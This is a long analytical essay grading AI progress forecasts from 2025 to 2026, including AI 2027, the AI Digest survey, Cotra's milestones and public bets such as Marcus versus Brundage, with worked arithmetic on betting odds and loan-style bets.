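| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
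| Uplift in AI software research | Growing through 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Growing fast | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The headline result was 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged only about 53%. They chose the category average because they are most uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing makes a model, and that seems the right choice.

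Several parts of the total are less reliable than it suggests. The scenario's 85% target for SWE-bench Verified was probably unattainable, largely regardless of the speed of progress. OpenAI's later audit implies that the highest fair score was about 83.6%.

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the authors had published two curves. The horizon grew slightly faster than in a central run of their April 2025 model, but much more slowly than on the graph they had shared with readers, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph that readers saw. Even the more favourable curve implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is at four hours on Naam's chart, and doubling every four months from there would lead to roughly 16 hours by December. Unless the newest models are far above that trend, actual horizons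 will have fallen well behind the curve they matched a year earlier.

Uplift has the oddest grade. Answering a reader on Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author attributed its low figure of 17% mostly to a change of mind about the starting level. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, so their estimate for early 2025 was too high. If they had believed that uplift was 1.2 and would reach 1.4 by December, but later decided that it had gone from 1.05 to 1.2, they would measure no progress from the original starting point even though uplift had grown a lot. In a reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

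### From a pace to a date

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or about December 2027 to May 2029. They also expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

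In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the change came from revising the list of predictions. The project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, including the one with the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, which would have raised the average even if nothing had happened in the meantime. It also dropped some computing predictions that had mostly been on pace, which would have lowered the average. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

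The authors were more critical of the scenario's account of mid-2026. They had written that China's government would consolidate its AI projects and make getting computing power a high priority, but they saw no sign of this. The scenario's leading company was also secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees, whereas the authors thought Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even against current AI agents. The scenario's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate, since the gap is about seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

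The speedup from AI had scored worst in February, but by November Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. The two grades don't measure exactly the same thing, but a change from far behind to well ahead in nine months means that nobody could measure the speedup properly in February.

These grades are provisional, as Lifland's comments show. In August he wrote that he was glad his median forecast from 2025 for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later he thought a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complains that people should have made many of these forecast changes months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

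### When authors grade themselves

The numbers show little sign that the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves generously. Of the three possible figures, 65%, 75% and 84%, they put the lowest in the headline. They also published the spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's qualitative grades are more open to doubt. They wrote that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on pace, but the descriptions had no resolution criteria. They admit that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that AI companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader graded it B or B-minus because nobody had specified how often. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors revised this to zero to two months, and the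 same reader asked which company they thought was leading.

The method also favours the authors, whoever applies it. A pace multiplier can show that a scenario is running late, but it can hardly show that the scenario is wrong. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's speed, the calculation still ends in superintelligence, just later. Someone who expects steady progress until 2029 and then a plateau would have forecast much the same numbers for 2025, so a good grade for that year doesn't favour either forecast. A fairer test would compare the scenario's accuracy with that of a simple forecast, such as a straight-line extension of each trend as it stood in April 2025.

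The November revision depends on a heavily redacted METR report, and Mother Jones reports that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions in a more disciplined way. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year ahead. The editors never change the wording after publication, and they print a one-line reason beside each verdict. Of their ten predictions from 2025, they counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The hit rate is therefore 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, and the editors warn readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. A probability on each prediction would help, but someone would still have to decide whether a half-fulfilled prediction came true.

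### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast AI progress over the next year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, describes the participants as fairly junior and worried. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

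These are their median forecasts for five benchmarks. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and RE-Bench uses open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
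| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced during the survey that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

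Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stayed below 90%, and doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because earlier checks had found an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's audit soon afterwards found a much higher rate, so the forecasters' overestimate may be due more to the benchmark than to their judgement. They underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, partly because many of them thought that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

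Their forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public opinion were worse. At the time, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Will its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
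| Will its rating for model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its rating for persuasion rise from medium to high? | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The three risk forecasts that resolved have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, and OpenAI decides its own ratings. The biological forecast is the more interesting failure because many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent new kinds of threat, but a rating of high only required a model to give meaningful help to people with basic training.

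Revenue was the biggest surprise. Respondents missed nearly half of it, even though they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from the survey page, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed growth of two to three times a year, while actual growth was about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

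Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the result. Across the seven numerical questions, 702 of 906 valid ranges (77%) did, close to the 80% expected from a well-calibrated group. The respondents were much better calibrated than the players of Carlini's quiz, who gave 90% ranges. Revenue was again the exception, with only 58% of ranges containing the result.

### Short timelines and longer ones

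Respondents who expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On a leaderboard where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39).

The "longer" timelines in this comparison were still fairly short. If half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, about four-fifths of the later group expected them in the 2030s. Hardly anyone in the survey thought AGI was several decades away, so the comparison leaves forecasts of that length largely untested.

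But people with very long timelines may not have done any worse. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mostly about what high benchmark scores mean for the arrival of AGI, and less about how high the scores will be.

### Why quoted predictions ran high and panels ran low

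Jessica Taylor concludes in *2025 in AI predictions* that notable public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Nine of the 12 she graded were overestimates. One person gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Another forecast a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the top score she found was 37.2%. A third was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of the year. The one clear underestimate was Taylor's own 2023 prediction that models would keep failing a certain word puzzle.

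Panels of forecasters have usually predicted too little progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. For June 2022, they expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt wrote that his own guesses had been even lower.

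The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks. It ended shortly before ChatGPT came out. In 2025, the institute checked the near-term forecasts and reported the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
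|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have got all of them wrong. The specialists did not do well either, since they also thought three of the four outcomes were unlikely.

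The institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters seems to have the same tendency. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the panel's members raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These records conflict much less than they appear to, because they come from different people answering different questions. Taylor collects statements that caught her attention, and she points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Suppose 100 people guess a benchmark score for the end of the year, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the result is 70. The average guess was 10 points too low. But the three highest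 guesses would typically be around 80 or above. If only those three are quoted, forecasters will appear to have overestimated AI.

The subject of a forecast matters as well. The quoted predictions were often about a dramatic event, such as AGI or the replacement of half of all white-collar jobs, while the panels estimated scores on existing tests, which can rise quickly without any such event. Familiarity with AI also made a difference. The tournament's superforecasters were generalists answering before ChatGPT's release. Most of AI Digest's respondents had worked on AI or studied it, and their benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results.

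Revenue doesn't quite fit this pattern, because people who knew the subject well still guessed far too low. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 respondents despite overestimating almost every benchmark. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she expected about $17 billion in revenue. She noted that her errors in 2025 ran opposite to the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical value.

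### Sceptics under the same rules

Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of that year. Taylor graded this as correct, and thought that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. The prediction is well specified, with a number, a deadline and a list of tasks, but it is weak evidence about timelines because someone who expected AGI in 2028 could easily have agreed with it. If Marcus would have given it a 97% chance and that person 85%, the result favours his view over theirs by a factor of only 1.14.

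*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes about 20 predictions for the end of 2027. Taylor Lunt, a programmer, wrote them down so that he could not later claim to have predicted something he hadn't. He thinks that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and bad at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. He blames two features of their design. A network has a limited number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps for each word it produces. It is also so wide that it can store many separate fragments of an idea where a person would have to learn one general version.

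| Lunt's forecast for the end of 2027 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Largely true already, if the games in ARC-AGI-3 count |
| AI does not generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Looks wrong in mathematics |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau | Looks wrong so far |
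| AI research is not fully automated | Open, and true at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| Nobody makes a game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027 | Open |
| AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving" | Depends on "meaningfully" |
| "Nothing particularly scary happens" | Depends on who is scared |

The prediction about breakthroughs matters most because it follows from his theory. He had discounted the Mathematical Olympiad in advance, arguing that a model could learn from millions of similar problems. That argument doesn't apply to the Riemann Hypothesis or to Erdős problems that nobody had solved. He could still argue that the proofs combine known methods, and Ruthenis's forecast ends up relying on the same argument. But the phrase "except by accident" also lets him call any breakthrough an accident, and no grader could prove him wrong.

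Lunt did better on productivity. He estimated in 2025 that AI improved his own programming by less than 25%, and said that people who reported more were mistaken. METR's follow-up trial found an improvement of 4% to 20%, though that is probably too low for current tools. His forecast that he will still have to drive any car he buys has the same problem as forecasts about AI models that developers don't sell, since the technology can exist without being for sale. A reader objected that Waymo's cars already drive themselves, but the company doesn't sell them.

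Lunt attached no probabilities to his forecasts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. He called the forecasts in *AI 2027* guesswork behind elaborate mathematics, and said his own were guesses too.

The June 2025 critique by titotal is even harder to grade, because it was mainly an argument about a model. Parts of it have held up well, and the AI Futures Project has since replaced the model. But if a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the original scenario will have been close to the truth despite its faulty calculation. Showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false, and a critic would need to make a separate forecast to get credit for predicting that the conclusion is false.

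### Forecasts that fall due at the end of 2026

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are among the most complete. They include medians, ranges and tasks at two levels of difficulty. In January she gave medians for three quantities that companies or evaluators already report.

| Quantity for the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon that METR has reported | 24 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
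| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 169 | 167 (September) |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Probably above $130 billion |

The revenue figure is the sum of numbers from two press reports. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both are right, forecasters who greatly underestimated revenue for 2025 will be too low again, although the total is well within Cotra's range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Her time-horizon forecast may be impossible to score precisely, because the result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both her estimate of 24 hours and her upper estimate of about 40, and METR doesn't trust its older test suite beyond 16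 hours.

Of the ten tasks, she gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance and each of the five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence published a progress report in August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Standing in August | Harder task (20%) | Standing in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
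| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

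With more than four months of the year left, Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The results will still match her probabilities exactly if the year ends with four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones done. She adds that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the grading for her. Their grades for the birthday party differed, and she accepted Sol's, which cast doubt on whether any AI had organised one. Fable at first graded the four-minute film as done, but the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. A forecaster who uses AI to judge what AI can do should check the evidence for each verdict, as she did.

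Cotra's forecast about whether an AI could write a mathematics paper from scratch remains unsettled. *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November, but that proof had a human co-author. People had also told Cotra that AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write such a paper alone.

She gave low probabilities to four extreme outcomes for 2026, with 10% for the near-complete automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outdoes the top human expert in every field, and less for the other two. If none of them happens by 31 December, the four forecasts will have an excellent mean Brier score of about 0.003. Anyone else who thought these outcomes improbable will also score well, so the score will be weak evidence of who understands AI best.

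Some of the predictions in Taylor's collection are also due, or nearly so. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He was right at a 50% success rate, based on METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At 80%, he would be wrong even with Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam's chart puts at four hours. Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster, thought it very likely that a data centre of at least one gigawatt would be fully operating before mid-2026. He seems to have missed narrowly, since the largest in Epoch AI's September ranking of AI data centres was about 946 megawatts. David Patterson said that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, and defined AGI as AI that can do all jobs. If this forecast fails, it receives an infinite penalty under the log score.

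*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He forecast AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, and the scorecard puts him well behind, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. According to reports from July and September, the two companies' combined annual revenue has since passed $100 billion. His revenue forecast may therefore turn out to be months late, or not late at all, depending on the date used and whose revenue counts. The scorecard leaves open his main claim, that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

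AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project announced it in January, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Uplift is a useful addition because the November forecasts mostly depend on it. It will also be the hardest to grade, since estimates from the available trials and staff surveys differ several-fold.

The oldest forecast to come due is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It ends in 2026 with AI assistants in wide use. Astral Codex Ten reviewed it in April 2025 and concluded that he had got nearly everything right. Lunt, who thinks *AI 2027* is very inaccurate, also calls the 2021 predictions quite accurate, and suggests that they were better than the later ones because Kokotajlo relied more on intuition and less on modelling.

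Among the misses that Astral Codex Ten lists, Kokotajlo expected advances in AI and government responses to it too late, and effects on the public too soon. He expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI-generated propaganda that he described had not appeared. AI Digest's respondents made a similar mistake three years later, when they underestimated Cybench scores and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

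## Betting on AI progress

A forecaster who bets on a written forecast loses money if it is wrong, and the person on the other side, who could also lose, has a reason to object early to vague terms. Tamay Besiroglu posted his bet on AI mathematics to the forecasting site Manifold as *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). Within ten weeks he had specified that the $100,000 budget per paper would not rise with inflation, that the AI had to do new research, and, in answer to a trader's question, that one success would normally not be enough.

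### What odds say about beliefs

The odds also suggest the minimum probability each side gives to winning, because someone who risks a to win b gains on average only if their chance of winning is above a/(a + b).

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not the critic Gary Marcus) estimated Remmelt's chance of winning at about 25% and 4%, respectively. Suppose Marcus sells Remmelt a ticket that pays $1 if the market crashes. At any price between 4 and 25 cents, both expect a profit. At 10 cents, Remmelt expects to gain 15 cents and Marcus 6 cents. Someone who saw only that price would learn that Remmelt's probability was above 10% and Marcus's was below it, but not by how much.

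The same arithmetic applies to two well-known bets on AI progress:

| Bettor | Claim | Risks | To win | Needs a chance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | AI will be able to do at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Gary Marcus | It won't | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Tamay Besiroglu | By March 2030, AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for *Annals* | 1 | 3 | 25% |
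| Daniel Litt | It won't | 3 | 1 | 75% |

### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024, two months after Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet decides who directs the $22,000. Losing therefore matters less than the stakes suggest, but the odds are still meaningful for someone who would have given the money away anyway.

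They later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which is fair, since he could accept them at any confidence above 9%. Brundage would need to be more than about 91% confident. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If that forecast was right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

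Nobody has ruled on the tasks yet, so the right-hand column is a judgement:

| Task | Can AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the characters | Arguably |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Arguably |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Yes for the games in ARC-AGI-3, unclear for "almost any" |
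| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguably |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | Long programs yes, "bug-free" doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No sign of it |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably, or nearly |

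Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it can't write the books or the screenplays, it has to do all the other tasks, including the discoveries. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI has a 30% chance at each of those three tasks and a 90% chance at each of the other seven. If the tasks were independent, Brundage would have about a 40% chance of winning, far below the 91% he needs.

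The discovery task could cause the biggest argument. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery, and whether it can shift a paradigm before anyone understands its proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands this one, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

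The task also allows only "little or no human involvement", but Alpöge was heavily involved. He says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

To pass the translation task, an AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, according to a later footnote. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time. The footnote also allows the AI to read up to N extra pages to trace a proof's sources, but N is listed as "TBA".

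The judges, whom the two men choose together, have broad discretion and may take months. They are supposed to ask whether a task was feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody tried it. If nobody seriously tries to get a great novel out of a model, the judges will have to guess whether one could have written it. They must also decide how much tailoring to each task to allow, because ten completely separate systems don't count. An unreleased model that proves theorems and a public one that writes briefs might be too separate.

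A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about whether AGI had arrived. One reader remarked that the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries go beyond what most people mean by AGI. An AI that did the other seven tasks perfectly would lose the bet for Brundage but could still do most people's intellectual work.

### Bets on AI mathematics

Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician with a reputation for resisting hype, judges his own bet with Besiroglu. In a February 2026 statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose and thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He left open whether a model could invent an important new concept or ask the right question, though an *Annals* paper doesn't always need either ability. He doubted that any part of mathematical research was closed to models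 in principle.

Some results since then fit the bet's terms better than others. The bet requires the AI to work without detailed mathematical guidance, so Alpöge's proof doesn't qualify. Litt said in 2025 that an autonomous proof of the Riemann Hypothesis should settle the question in Besiroglu's favour. A proof arrived 18 months later, but it was not autonomous.

The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are better evidence. Most came from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and many are in number theory. The most celebrated one, which did not come from a single prompt, greatly narrows the region where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have won a human an instant Fields Medal.

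The budget also rules out some of the famous results. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Its ordinary results seem much cheaper. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for the October release cost no more than its August solutions, which were under $2,000 each, the total was at most $8 million. To stay within $100,000 per paper, including the failures, $8 million would have to yield 80 papers of *Annals* quality. The journal publishes only about 40 papers a year.

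Besiroglu will very probably win the bet, although it is unclear whether the cost of failed attempts counts. One trader asked if it would be enough for a few of several thousand attempts to succeed, or if the average cost per success had to stay under $100,000. Another trader thought the average cost was what mattered, but advised checking with Besiroglu. Even on that stricter reading, more than three years remain for costs to fall, and Litt has said he means to give Besiroglu the win if the case is unclear.

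Litt has already lost a smaller bet. In December 2024 he bet Matt Schwartz $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2026, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It was still a good bet. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of this year, according to Understanding AI. At 10%, Litt's expected profit was $160. But losing should make him less sure of his view of AI.

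Besiroglu had once bet on longer AI timelines. He and Matthew Barnett wagered that at most one event on a list would happen by the end of 2025, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The list included a strong score on the MATH benchmark, a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and a robot that reliably washes dishes. AI achieved the first two, so he and Barnett apparently lost. He had already taken the optimistic side against Litt before the gold medal.

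### Bets for people who expect money to become worthless

An ordinary bet on AGI makes no sense for someone who expects money to lose its value afterwards because AI will have either killed everyone or made most goods nearly free. Suppose this person thinks AGI is 80% likely within five years, and a sceptic offers them a $100 bet at even odds. They couldn't use the money if they won, so the bet leaves them with a 20% chance of losing $100 and nothing to gain, an expected loss of $20. Even if they were certain AGI would arrive in time, they would only expect to break even.

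A loan-style bet avoids this. The sceptic pays the believer X now, and the believer repays a larger sum R after t years if nothing has happened. Let p be the believer's probability of AGI within t years and r the yearly interest rate, which converts future money into today's. The believer gains X today. The expected cost in today's money is:

(1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^t

The believer breaks even when this equals X, which gives:

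p = 1 − X(1 + r)^t / R

If the sceptic pays the believer $100 now, the believer pays back $300 in five years and interest is 5%, then (1 + r)^t is 1.276. The break-even probability of AGI is p = 1 − 127.6/300, or about 57%. A believer who puts the probability above 57% should expect to gain. The sceptic could have invested the $100 and had $128, so they should expect to gain if they put the probability below 57%.

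In December 2024 the newsletter writer Ben Chugg paid Greg Colbourn $1,000 in exchange for $2,000 in January 2030 (Chugg, *January 2025 updates*, 2025). Colbourn thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone before then. At 5% interest, he breaks even if that chance is about 36%. The bet needs no judge, because Colbourn owes the money if both men are alive in 2030, but a bet on AGI would need a definition of AGI.

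The break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate. These are the figures for $100 now and $300 in five years:

| Interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 25% | Below zero |

Someone paying 25% interest on a credit card should take the $100 to reduce that debt even if they think AGI is impossible. Accepting a loan-style bet is therefore evidence about a person's finances as well as their beliefs.

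The formula also assumes that the believer has no cheaper way to spend money early, but a believer with savings does. Suppose they put the chance of AGI at 70%. The loan-style bet is worth about $30 to them in today's money, because they get $100 and expect to repay about $70. Spending $100 of their own savings gains them $70, because they had only a 30% chance of being able to use that money later.

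### Does refusing to bet show insincerity?

Sceptics often say that people who really believed in short timelines would bet on them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk such a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk accepted neither offer. His forecast was wrong, but his refusal was poor evidence that he didn't believe it, since $10 million is too little to matter to him.

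Most people have better reasons to refuse such a bet. Anyone who can borrow $100 from a bank at 8% would owe $147 after five years, so they have no reason to promise a sceptic $300. One reader of Planned Obsolescence offered Cotra bets of up to $10,000 and asked for terms that would suit them both, given that he could invest his money and she could take out loans. If he can earn 5%, the repayment on $100 must be between $128 and $147. At $147 the break-even probability is only 13%, so her accepting the bet would be little evidence that she held short timelines.

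Sceptics risk not being repaid, because a believer who expects the world to end may have spent everything by the time the debt falls due. On the $300 terms, a sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance still expects a profit if the chance of repayment is above 45%, but collecting from a stranger after five years may not be worth the trouble.

Agreeing on terms for a $100 bet can take hours that are worth more than $100, but a large bet is risky even for someone who is right about the odds. A person who is 60% sure of winning and can bet at even odds maximises the long-run growth of their money by staking 20% of it, and most people would want to stake less.

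Bettors must also trust the judge. One Manifold trader wanted to bet against Besiroglu's claim but was wary because a company might announce an autonomous result after giving the AI a lot of undisclosed human help.

Reputation can matter more than the money at stake. A public loss can damage someone's reputation for years, so a cautious person may decline a bet they expect to win. But people can also stake their reputation instead of money, which helps when money is the obstacle to betting. Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only credibility on their Olympiad forecast.

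These replies don't justify refusing every bet that ends before AGI is due. A forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 can bet on METR's time horizons for next June and still have time to spend any winnings. If they refuse such bets and also won't write down a probability, which puts no money at risk, it is reasonable to doubt how firmly they hold the view.

Accepting a bet is much stronger evidence of a forecaster's sincerity than refusing one is of insincerity. Suppose 10% of sincere forecasters would take a particular bet, and 2% of insincere ones would. Someone who is 70% sure that a forecaster is sincere should be 92% sure if the forecaster accepts, but still 68% sure if they refuse.
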